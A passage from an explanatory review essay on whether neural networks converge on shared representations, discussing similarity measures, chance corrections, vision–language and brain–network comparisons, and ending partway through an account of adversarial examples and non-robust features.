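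The more surprising result came from comparing vision networks with language models. These can't take the same input, so the researchers gave the vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

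The result also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a form of representational similarity that uses every pair of items, and found only a very weak trend. They switched to comparing near neighbours because it may not matter whether two networks agree on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That choice is reasonable, but it means the claim depends on one kind of measure, which *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls an unfortunate limitation.

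### Agreement by chance

Larger networks can score higher even when they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. One cause is a network's width, meaning the number of units in a layer. Suppose two networks respond at random to the same items. With a limited number of items, each unit in one network will correlate slightly with each unit in the other by accident. CKA adds up the squares of such correlations, so they don't cancel out, and wider networks have more of them. In the simplest case, where all units vary independently and by the same amount, two unrelated networks with *d* units each will score about

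*d* / (*n* + *d*)

on *n* items. With 1,024 items, that is 0.16 for networks with 200 units, 0.5 for networks with 1,024 and 0.89 for networks with 8,192. The units in real networks overlap in what they respond to, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with width.

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs to compare, so their best match will be higher on average even if every match is accidental, just as the highest of ten die rolls averages 5.8 while a single roll averages 3.5.

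Width affects nearest-neighbour overlap much less, because the researcher fixes the number of neighbours. If two networks are unrelated, an item's neighbours in one are no more likely than any other items to be its neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap for *k* neighbours among *n* items is *k*/(*n* − 1). For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, that is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues' best score was about sixteen times higher than this, though their search through the layers also raised the chance level somewhat.

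Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes at once:

1. They compute the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. They shuffle the items in one network, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole computation. Any agreement that remains is accidental.
3. They do this hundreds of times and find the score *τ* that shuffled items exceed only about 5% of the time.
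4. They replace the original score *s* with (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or with zero if *s* is below *τ*.

A CKA score of 0.6 would shrink to 0.2 if *τ* were 0.5, but an overlap of 0.16 would shrink only to 0.14 if *τ* were 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models, using Huh and colleagues' pictures and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the overall layout or on the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since two networks with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours, but not the other way round.

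### Which items are related, and how closely

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The global trend might therefore have faded because CKA depends on exact distances, not because it is global.

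To separate the two, they used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*. This is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, the agreement also remained after correcting for chance and generally rose with the networks' ability. The score's correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968.

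This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, so two networks that agree about nearest neighbours will share much of their trees. The tree also contains longer links that join separate groups, but the score doesn't measure how many of these the networks share.

The researchers then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. In the mildest version, a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to 91%, and networks kept about 85% of their original agreement. In a stricter version, the same difference reduced the weight to 39%, and networks kept between 35% and 39% of their agreement. When even a 1% difference greatly reduced the weight, they kept less than 6%, but independently trained networks can hardly be expected to match lengths that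 closely. More informatively, agreement also rose less with capability in the stricter versions, so more capable networks gained less in agreement about distances than in agreement about which items are related. The results were similar for local and global links until the tests became very strict.

### How fine the agreement is

An item's nearest neighbours in a small collection may not be very near. If a collection contains one car, one truck and a thousand animals, any network that can tell vehicles from animals will put the car next to the truck. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the comparison with much larger collections. A vision network and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but 0.8% among 15 million.

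In a larger collection, each network finds closer neighbours for an item, but the vision and language networks find different ones. A vision network may match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car in any pose. The measure itself doesn't cause the fall in agreement, because pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the enlarged collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between pictures and text stayed steady.

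Huh and colleagues compared each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, or about the nearest 1%. The agreement they found, which survived Gröger and colleagues' correction, therefore concerns broad groups such as vehicles and animals. Koepke and colleagues found the same limit on the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision networks. Among a million items, better models still agreed more about the nearest 1%, but no longer about the ten nearest neighbours.

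They also tested 55 language models, including many released since 2024, in the original set-up. Agreement with vision networks had stopped rising with ability when they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the rise partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text. They compared all the models with the same family of vision networks, so agreement might rise again if vision networks improved too.

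Short captions could explain some of the disagreement, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even then, similarities among items matched only 51% to 58% as well between vision networks and language models as between two vision networks. Both kinds of network represented fine detail consistently but arranged it differently. The researchers compare them to animals with overlapping *Umwelten*. The results fit the world-given view for broad groups, but for finer groups they fit the view that concepts depend on the observer's senses.

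### Language models before and after a decision

Two networks that organise their inputs alike may still use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied this in 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion adjustable weights. Usama and Chang gave the models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded each layer's activity at the end of each question.

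Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at what they call the decision, the first layer whose activity lets a simple classifier predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Across 14 of the models, the average CKA between two models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. CKA fell by more than 0.4 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that language models are similar in how they encode a question but not in how they produce an answer.

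Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). If networks became alike by representing reality well, they should have been more alike on the questions they got right. They were in mathematics, where the scores were 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. This would fit the shared-pressure view, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on other subjects with few correct methods.

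Training made the language models less alike, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis. Their average similarity was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, and their nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.592 and 0.435 respectively. Networks of similar design evidently transform the same text in similar ways before they have learned anything, so a high similarity score between two language models is poor evidence that they have learned the same thing. This objection is weaker for comparisons between pictures and captions, because the two networks receive completely different inputs.

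The exact figures may be unreliable because Usama and Chang didn't apply Gröger and colleagues' correction. CKA is most inflated when a layer has more units than there are questions, which is usually the case for language models of this size. Usama and Chang also report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in another part of the study, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. The decision point marks where correctness becomes predictable, but a model may settle on its answer earlier or later. Late layers also prepare the next word or part of a word from each model's own vocabulary, so they could differ even if two models reasoned in the same way. The study is stronger evidence that similarity varies greatly between layers than that models reason differently.

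### Translation without a dictionary

A harder test of shared organisation is whether one network's representations can be translated into another's without any examples of matching items. Two unlabelled maps of the same three towns can be matched if the distances between the towns are all different, because only one way of laying one map over the other will fit. If the towns are equally far apart, several ways will fit, and there is no way to tell which town is which. Translation therefore works only if the two networks share a layout with enough distinctive detail.

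Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They trained a translator on a million passages from one model and a million different passages from another. It had to meet three main requirements:

- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from the target model's real lists.
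- Translating a list into the other model's form and back should return the original.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

The researchers then translated the lists for thousands of new passages and checked how often the closest real list belonged to the right passage. With 8,192 passages to choose from, all from the same source as the training text, a random guess would almost never be right. The table gives the share of correct matches for three pairs of models.

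| Translation | Wikipedia text, untranslated | Wikipedia text, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the best evidence of convergence. Granite and GTR were built from different earlier networks, and their raw lists did not match at all, yet the translator found the right passage almost every time. This agreement is far more detailed than any found between pictures and text. Jha and colleagues claim it only for networks with the same kind of input and the same training goal, and the shared-pressure view would predict the same limit.

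The match in the last row may come from shared ancestry. GTE and Stella both started from a language network called BERT, and their lists matched perfectly without a translator. E5 also started from BERT, and it matched both of them almost perfectly. Two models with different names and different later training can therefore agree because the same earlier network shaped them both, much as two related species may share a concept they inherited.

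Medical records were harder, perhaps because they closely resemble one another and contain language that was rare in the translator's training data. Translation preserved some information even in the worst case, where GTR's translated lists ranked the right record about 1,400th out of 8,192 on average. Guessing would rank it about 4,100th.

### Models of matter and motion

Agreement between models on captions and passages of text can reflect how people write and what they photograph. Networks that model physical systems are a useful comparison because their subject depends less on what people choose to describe. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) uses five collections of molecules, materials and proteins to compare scientific models with different kinds of input and different training tasks. The models' representations were significantly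 alike, and became more alike as performance improved.

The world-given view predicts this, since the behaviour of molecules doesn't depend on who is studying them. But these networks were all built to model the same physics, so the result doesn't show that a network built for another purpose would arrive at the same representation of a protein. Scientists also chose which substances to include.

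World models, which predict what will happen next in an environment, allow a more controlled comparison. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several with the same kind of predictor and training goal, but used a different, fixed vision network to supply each one's input. They trained the models on five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a pile of loose grains. During training, they measured how much each predictor's nearest neighbours overlapped with those in a reference model that had performed well.

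In most environments, predictors that received input from transformers moved closer to the reference. Overlap was usually lower in the predictors' early states than in the vision networks, then often rose again as the predictors learned, so they weren't simply copying a similarity already present in their input. In several cases, the researchers could also join part of one predictor to part of another through a small trained adapter, and the combination still planned actions with little loss.

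The predictor that received input from ResNet, an older design that applies small filters across an image, did not converge with the rest. It was also poor at most of the tasks, so it may not have learned enough to converge, though it succeeded on the maze 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the models that stayed closest to the reference. Li and colleagues conclude that design limits convergence, at least over the training they observed. This is a problem for a theory on which the world alone supplies the concepts, because every model saw the same world and had the same goal.

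### Shared data and shared design

Most of these results have a simpler explanation than convergence on reality, because the networks have similar designs and learned from similar data. Large language models are trained on overlapping parts of the internet, and many vision networks on overlapping sets of photographs. According to Usama and Chang, experiments by Zeyu Li and colleagues in 2025 showed that overlap in data and tasks makes networks more similar. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce the broad agreement between pictures and text.

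Training data may even explain part of the trend among Huh and colleagues' 78 vision networks. Dozens of them were trained on a variety of real and artificial image sets. The networks trained on artificial images were probably also the weaker ones. If so, the weak networks may have differed more from one another because their training images were more varied, not because they were weak.

The training task also matters. CLIP, which was trained on captions, matched language models more closely than other vision networks did. After further training to sort photographs into fixed classes, it matched them less closely, even though the photographs still showed the same world.

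But shared data can't explain everything. In a 2015 experiment described by Huh and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple fitted connection. One network had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places, yet the combined network worked well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones, much as Usama and Chang found in language models. The two sets of photographs still have a lot in common, however, including edges, surfaces, daylight and the habits of photographers.

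Two sets of photographs are alike partly because they show the same world, so similar data is an alternative to the world-given view only when the similarity comes from people's choices about what to write about and photograph. Comparing more networks that learned from the internet can't separate these possibilities. That would take networks with different designs that learned from recordings nobody had selected, such as the output of sensors left running in different places. If those networks still grouped things alike, and as finely as text models do, human choices would be a poor explanation.

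### What similarity leaves open

Some philosophers accept that networks organise items alike but deny that this shows what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base their argument on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a network receives a picture of a dog or of a badly lit horse. The pattern might represent dogs, so that the response to the horse is a mistake, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses, so that there is no mistake. The pattern occurs on the same occasions either way, so a record of when it occurs can't show which it represents.

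Comparing two networks doesn't help determine which of the two things the pattern represents. Both networks could respond to the same badly lit horses, and their representational similarity would then be perfect in either case.

Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which a pattern gets its content from how later processes use it to succeed at a task. If a network uses the pattern to decide when to throw a ball for something to fetch, then responding to the horse is a mistake. Some older theories tied content to evolutionary history, which would rule out artificial networks, but Shea allows learning to play the same role.

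Two networks can evidently share a pattern that neither relies on very much. In one of Usama and Chang's experiments, a classifier trained on one model's activity predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. But when the researchers removed the part of the activity that carried this information, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. The classifier's advantage over guessing was small, however, and the information may also exist elsewhere in a form that the method couldn't remove.

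*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that networks become alike but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues' idealised world consists of events with certain probabilities, and the paper objects that a set of probabilities isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This seems easy to repair by restating the hypothesis as the claim that networks converge on one way of representing those probabilities. Landau and Keren's objection is harder to answer, but it applies only to the stronger claim that networks are recovering the structure of reality itself. They accept that networks may be converging on similar statistical summaries of their data.

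The difference matters because a concept has to guide inference or action. To show that two networks share the concept *dog*, a researcher would have to alter the relevant pattern in each network and check that this changed its conclusions about the animal, such as whether it might bark.

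## Whether machines represent objects as brains do

Two networks could group dogs in the same way even if no animal groups them that way, so researchers compare networks with brains. They most often use the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, which groups objects much as the human one does.

### Better networks, worse matches

Early evidence of agreement came from Daniel Yamins and colleagues, who built a network that could predict how neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex respond to pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) then tested whether that network and others could separate categories of object as well as the neurons do. They showed two macaques 1,960 images of cars, fruits, animals and other objects, each at a random size, position and angle on an unrelated background. Each image appeared for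 a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex. The researchers then measured how accurately a rule of a given complexity could identify an object's category from this activity, and did the same with the activity of several networks. To make the comparison fair, they matched the networks to the recordings in number of units and amount of noise.

Older models of the visual system did poorly, but the newest networks matched the neurons. Models that separated the categories well also tended to predict the responses at individual recording sites well, and the similarities between their representations of different images tended to be closer to those in the monkeys' brains. Cadieu and colleagues left open whether the networks and the brain worked in the same way. Nobody had trained the leading networks to imitate neurons, so the result raised the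 hope that better image classifiers would automatically be better models of the brain.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) looked at Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings. As networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose to about 70%, they became better models of the inferior temporal cortex, eventually accounting for about half of the variation in its neurons' responses. Networks more accurate than that have matched the neurons less well.

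The same reversal appeared when Linsley and colleagues compared several hundred networks with a second set of recordings. Of these networks, 111 classified photographs about as accurately as people do. EVA-02, a 2023 network that did better than people, matched the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019. Neither size, design nor training data explained which of the more accurate networks matched the neurons better.

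One possible reason is that the best classifiers rely on different parts of a picture than people do. In an online game, people highlighted the parts that helped them recognise an object, and the researchers compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, the agreement rose at first and then dropped steeply, as networks came to use backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts people had highlighted, the networks matched the monkeys' neurons better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) had already reported the decline and this remedy.

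Huh and colleagues expect more capable networks to converge on one model of reality. If brains have such a model too, the most capable networks should match them best, so the decline seems to conflict with their view. But their argument concerns systems that do many things well, and accuracy on ImageNet measures ability at one task. A network may gain its last few points of accuracy by learning that a certain watermark goes with a certain label, which would not help it with other tasks.

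### Predicting the network from the brain

These comparisons used the network to predict neurons' responses, but not the reverse, so their scores can't detect anything that the network has and the brain lacks. Suppose a brain responds only to an object's shape, while a network has three units, one for shape, one for watermarks and one that adds the two together. The network predicts the brain's response perfectly. If shapes and watermarks vary independently and by the same amount, the brain's response predicts all of the variation in the first unit, none in the second and half in the third, for an average of 50%.

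Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, of York University in Toronto, tested both how well networks predict neurons and how well neurons predict networks. Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of objects such as bears, faces, chairs and planes, SciTechDaily reports. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units poorly. Muzellec and Kar call prediction from neurons to networks *reverse predictivity*. They found no such imbalance when they compared one monkey's neurons with another's.

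Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, had earlier described the imbalance in networks of several designs, from AlexNet to a vision transformer, using recordings from 288 sites in two macaques. They also asked 80 people to tell pairs of objects apart in the 1,320 images. The tenth of a network's units that best matched the neurons predicted both people's and macaques' performance more accurately than the tenth that matched worst.

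This suggests that the part of a network that resembles the brain is also the part that matters for behaviour. But a unit that cleanly separates faces from cars will be easy to predict from neurons that do the same, and will also help predict when people confuse faces with cars. Both findings may therefore arise because some units track the objects in the images and others track something else.

A low reverse score can also occur without extra content in the network, because electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the area and may miss those that correspond to a given unit. The comparison between monkeys partly addresses this concern, since similar samples were enough to relate one brain to another. But rarer kinds of neuron, missing from both samples, might still have predicted more of the networks' units.

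Reverse predictivity is also limited by its linear rule. A brain might have one neuron for red and one for square, while a network unit responds only to things that are both. The unit's response could be worked out fully from the two neurons. But if half of all objects are red and half are square, independently of each other, the best linear rule accounts for only two-thirds of the unit's variation. Reverse predictivity therefore can't distinguish a network that uses features the brain lacks from one that combines the same features differently.

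Researchers can reduce the imbalance by changing how a network trains. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, worked with a network that learns without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture. In its original form, macaque neurons accounted for 12% of the variation in its units. The researchers then added a penalty that controlled how a layer's activity spreads over its *principal components*, which are its independent directions of variation, ranked from largest to smallest. They assumed that the share of variation in the *i*th component is roughly proportional to

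*i*^(−α)

so a larger α concentrates the activity in fewer directions. With α at 1, the second component has half as much variation as the first, and with α at 2 it has a quarter as much. In the networks with the largest α, which was between 1.2 and 1.6, the neurons accounted for 29% of the variation in the units.

Kostousov and colleagues combine the forward score *F* and the reverse score *R* as

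2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

and report that this rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward predictivity as modest. However, a combined score of 31% with a reverse score of 29% implies a forward score of only about 33%, and the original network's must have been above 40%. The altered network was easier to predict from the brain, but it also predicted the brain less well. It may have lost some of its own features without gaining any of the brain's, since a network that does less is easier to predict.

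How well networks match the brain also depends on what the animal is doing. Most benchmarks use recordings from monkeys that are only looking at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with the neurons of two macaques, first when the monkeys passively viewed images and then when they discriminated between objects in the same images. The match was worse during the task, although the researchers had expected it to be better because the networks had also learned to recognise objects.

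### How alike human brains are

A network's match to a brain is hard to judge without knowing how well one brain matches another. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a network should count as brain-like only if it differs from a brain no more than individual brains differ from one another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) applies a similar idea to the rule fitted to relate a network to a brain. It finds what kind of rule is needed to relate one animal's brain to another's, then allows only that kind when comparing networks with brains.

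Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, provide such a comparison for people. They adapted the method of translating between text models without a dictionary to brain scans of eight people, each of whom had seen up to 10,000 photographs. The procedure had four steps:

1. For each person separately, they compressed the brain activity into a list of numbers that stayed as stable as possible when the same photograph appeared again.
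2. They grouped each person's lists into clusters and matched the clusters between people by how similar they were to one another. The two people had seen different photographs, so there were no matching pairs to learn from.
3. They used the matched clusters to find a rotation that laid one person's lists over another's, and refined it in repeated rounds.
4. They combined the rotations between pairs of people into one space for all eight.

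A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so it works only if the two layouts are already much alike. The researchers tested it on 515 photographs that every participant had seen, measuring how often they could use one person's brain activity to identify the right photograph from another's. They also tried to predict people's brain activity from four networks, this time using matching pairs. The table gives the percentage of photographs identified correctly. Guessing would score 0.2%.

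| Comparison | Matching pairs for fitting | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person, rotation | No | 78% |
| Person to person, space shared by all eight | No | 82% |
| Person to person, best linear rule | Yes | 89% |
| Best network to person, nearest equivalent of a rotation | Yes | 29% |
| Best network to person, flexible linear rule | Yes | 51% |

People's brains therefore matched each other much better than any network matched them, even though the networks had the advantage of matching pairs. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used only each network's final layer. They also acknowledge that compressing everyone's brain activity by the same procedure may have made people look more alike.

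They also tried mapping each person's brain activity into a network's representation and comparing people there. When the network was a language model, the similarities among photographs agreed better between people than they did with the direct rotation, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.63. But this method identified the right photograph only 35% of the time. Mapping into the language model seems to have preserved the broad layout that people share but lost the detail that distinguishes one photograph from another. Koepke and colleagues found much the same limit when they compared vision networks with language models.

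All three views predict that people will organise photographs in similar ways, so the result is more useful as a standard for judging networks than as evidence for any one view.

### Language models and brain recordings

Language models can also predict activity in the human visual cortex from captions of the pictures people see. Some researchers took this as a sign that language has shaped human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tested the idea by comparing four people with six macaques on the same 1,000 captioned photographs. Language models, vision networks and networks trained on both text and images showed very similar patterns of success in predicting brain activity in the two species. Macaques have no language, so a language model's ability to predict brain activity is poor evidence that the brain organises what it sees by words. The models probably succeed because captions mention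 the objects in a picture, which the visual cortex of both species distinguishes anyway.

Other studies compare language models with brain activity in people who are reading or listening. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that they broadly support Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, partly because several found that larger language models predict brain activity better. In one study, each doubling in model size improved the predictions by about the same amount.

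But some of the studies they review point the other way. One compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and found that the benefit of size shrank or reversed once the researchers accounted for the larger number of units. A larger model gives a fitted rule more units to use, whatever the model has learned. In another study, models that had read 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, matched brains almost as well as models that had read billions. Further gains in predicting text didn't improve the match. Models with extra training to follow instructions matched brains about 6% better in one study, but no better in another that took size into account.

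López-Cardona and colleagues note that 22 of the 25 studies predicted brain activity from the model, not the reverse. Those studies could have missed an imbalance like the one Muzellec and Kar found in vision. The review shows that language models contain much of the information in these brain scans, but it doesn't show that people and models organise language alike.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 networks trained on brain activity itself, in the form of EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The networks processed recordings of six people watching three hours of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. The researchers rated each network by how well its activity predicted standard features of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands. Within each family of networks, those that predicted these features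 better also represented the recordings more like networks from other families did, as measured by both nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA.

Waehner and colleagues also compared the EEG networks with language models that read descriptions of the scenes. Moments close together in a recording are alike whatever is on the screen, so they corrected for chance by shifting one series in time instead of shuffling it. The better EEG networks agreed more with language models on CKA, but not consistently on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues, by contrast, had found that only agreement on nearest neighbours clearly increased between vision networks and language models. Waehner and colleagues suggest that sights and sounds determine which moments of EEG are nearest neighbours, while meaning has a weaker effect spread across the whole recording, but they didn't test this. The study had six viewers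 and one programme, so the discrepancy may not replicate. The agreement among the EEG networks is more convincing, but it shows only that they found similar regularities in brain recordings, not that networks trained on other things come to resemble brains.

### Brain-like parts that do little of the work

Even a close match doesn't show that the matching part of a network does anything important. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested this in 17 language models with 3 billion to 72 billion adjustable weights. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and had to supply the eighth, in this case B. The models solved the same puzzles with words or symbols in place of icons.

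The researchers studied *attention heads*, the many small components that draw information from earlier parts of a language model's input. They gave each head several scores. The brain score measured representational similarity, which is how closely the similarities among eight kinds of pattern in the head's output matched those in people's EEG, timed to the moments when their eyes landed on an icon. A second score measured how much a head contributed to the answer. To find it, the researchers inserted the head's output from intact puzzles into a scrambled one and measured how much more likely the right answer became. A third measured how consistently a head represented the abstract pattern when the symbols, language or form of the question changed.

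A head's brain score was almost uncorrelated with its contribution to the answer, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the models. The researchers then disabled heads in order of each measure and compared the damage with that caused by disabling the same number of heads at random. The table shows where the average extra damage was greatest.

| Heads disabled first | Extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads disabled |
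|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Most consistent on the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most like the EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Many of the most brain-like heads attended either to repeated symbols or to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. The heads that attended to the odd one out also matched where people looked, but they contributed little to the models' accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B solved 71.5% of one set of puzzles with all its heads active, and 63.5% after the researchers disabled 800 of these heads, about a sixth of all the heads in the model. Disabling 800 random heads usually brought it below 50%. Pinier and colleagues conclude that the resemblance mostly concerns how a model reads the puzzle and has little to do with how it finds the answer.

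The brain score is a rough measure. Eight patterns make only 28 pairs, and the researchers averaged the EEG over all the participants, so errors in the score could hide a real relationship. The score can't be entirely noise, because disabling the most brain-like heads did more damage than disabling random ones in 15 of the 17 models. Nobody knows, however, whether people need the matching EEG signal to solve the puzzle. As in the models, the signal may reflect noticing the odd icon, and people may find the answer through other brain activity that the electrodes missed.

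*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but the two results are compatible. The researchers trained language models to predict text while reducing their match to brain recordings. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models whose match the researchers preserved. This experiment changed what a whole model represents, while the other disabled particular components. Information that brains and models share may therefore be useful for language even if the components that most resemble a brain signal on one puzzle aren't the ones that solve it.

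### What each view makes of a partial overlap

On the world-given view, the features that networks and brains share would be the natural ones, and the rest of the network would consist of shortcuts, such as relying on watermarks. The link between brain-like units and behaviour fits this view. But if the view is right, the shared part should grow as networks improve, and in image classifiers it has shrunk. Supporters have to argue that ImageNet is a poor measure of general ability, which is reasonable, but they need a better measure to show it.

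The shared-pressure view explains the decline more easily. A classifier can benefit from watermarks, which are useless to a macaque, and it never has to grasp a branch, so further training on labels could make the two represent objects less similarly. Training networks on the parts people highlighted helped, but it gave them human judgments to copy, so the benefit doesn't show that similar pressures would have produced the same result. As a better test, Linsley and colleagues propose training large networks with the kinds of data and learning that shape animal vision.

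On the observer-relative view, the overlap consists of whatever distinctions a macaque and a network both happen to pick up and use. The shared features would then be no more natural than the watermarks, which belong to the network's *Umwelt* just as butyric acid belongs to the tick's.

Each of these views allows for some agreement and some difference, so measuring the size of the overlap won't decide between them. Testing whether different animals overlap with the same part of a network would be more informative. Researchers could record from neurons in pigeons and macaques looking at the same photographs, and check whether both species' neurons predict the same network units well. If the two species matched different units, that would support the observer-relative view. If they matched the same ones, inheritance from a common ancestor would be an unlikely explanation, though both species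 might still have adapted to similar demands of life in daylight.

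## Whether agreement survives unfamiliar inputs

Most of the comparisons so far used ordinary photographs, which quite different rules can sort the same way. To tell such rules apart, researchers need an input that the rules sort differently, like the banana in the earlier example. With an artificial network, they can compute, rather than guess, an input on which the network and people will disagree.

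If a concept comes from the world and a network has learned it, the network should still agree with people on unfamiliar inputs. On the shared-pressure view, agreement should fail where networks and people learned under different conditions, and return when researchers remove the difference. On the observer-relative view, agreement should fail wherever either networks or people rely on a pattern that the other can't perceive.

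### Patterns that people don't use

An *adversarial image* is one altered so slightly that people see no real difference, but a network mislabels it. Kulveit's example in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* is a picture of an apple that a classifier confidently labels a toaster.

The alteration can be slight because the attacker spreads it over the whole image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a very simple network scores how cat-like an image is by multiplying each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. An attacker who knows these weights can move every number by 3% of its range in whichever direction raises the score. This raises the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score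 by about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can still calculate which way to change each number.

An image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training pictures, which would be odd if each error were a random flaw. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks are all responding to patterns that really do predict the label. In their terms, a feature *f* computes a number from an image *x*. Let *y* be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and scale the feature so that it averages zero. The feature is useful if the average of

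*y* · *f*(*x*)

is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to every image. Suppose that a feature for pointed ears averages 0.5, and that small changes can lower this only to 0.4. A feature for some faint texture might average 0.8 but fall to −1.2 under attack. Training that rewards only accuracy will favour the texture, which Ilyas and colleagues would call a *non-robust feature*.

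They tested the idea as follows:

1. They took an ordinary photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose a new label for it, such as *cat*.
2. They altered the photograph slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled it *cat*, although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network only on pictures like this, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

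In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
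| Altered, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

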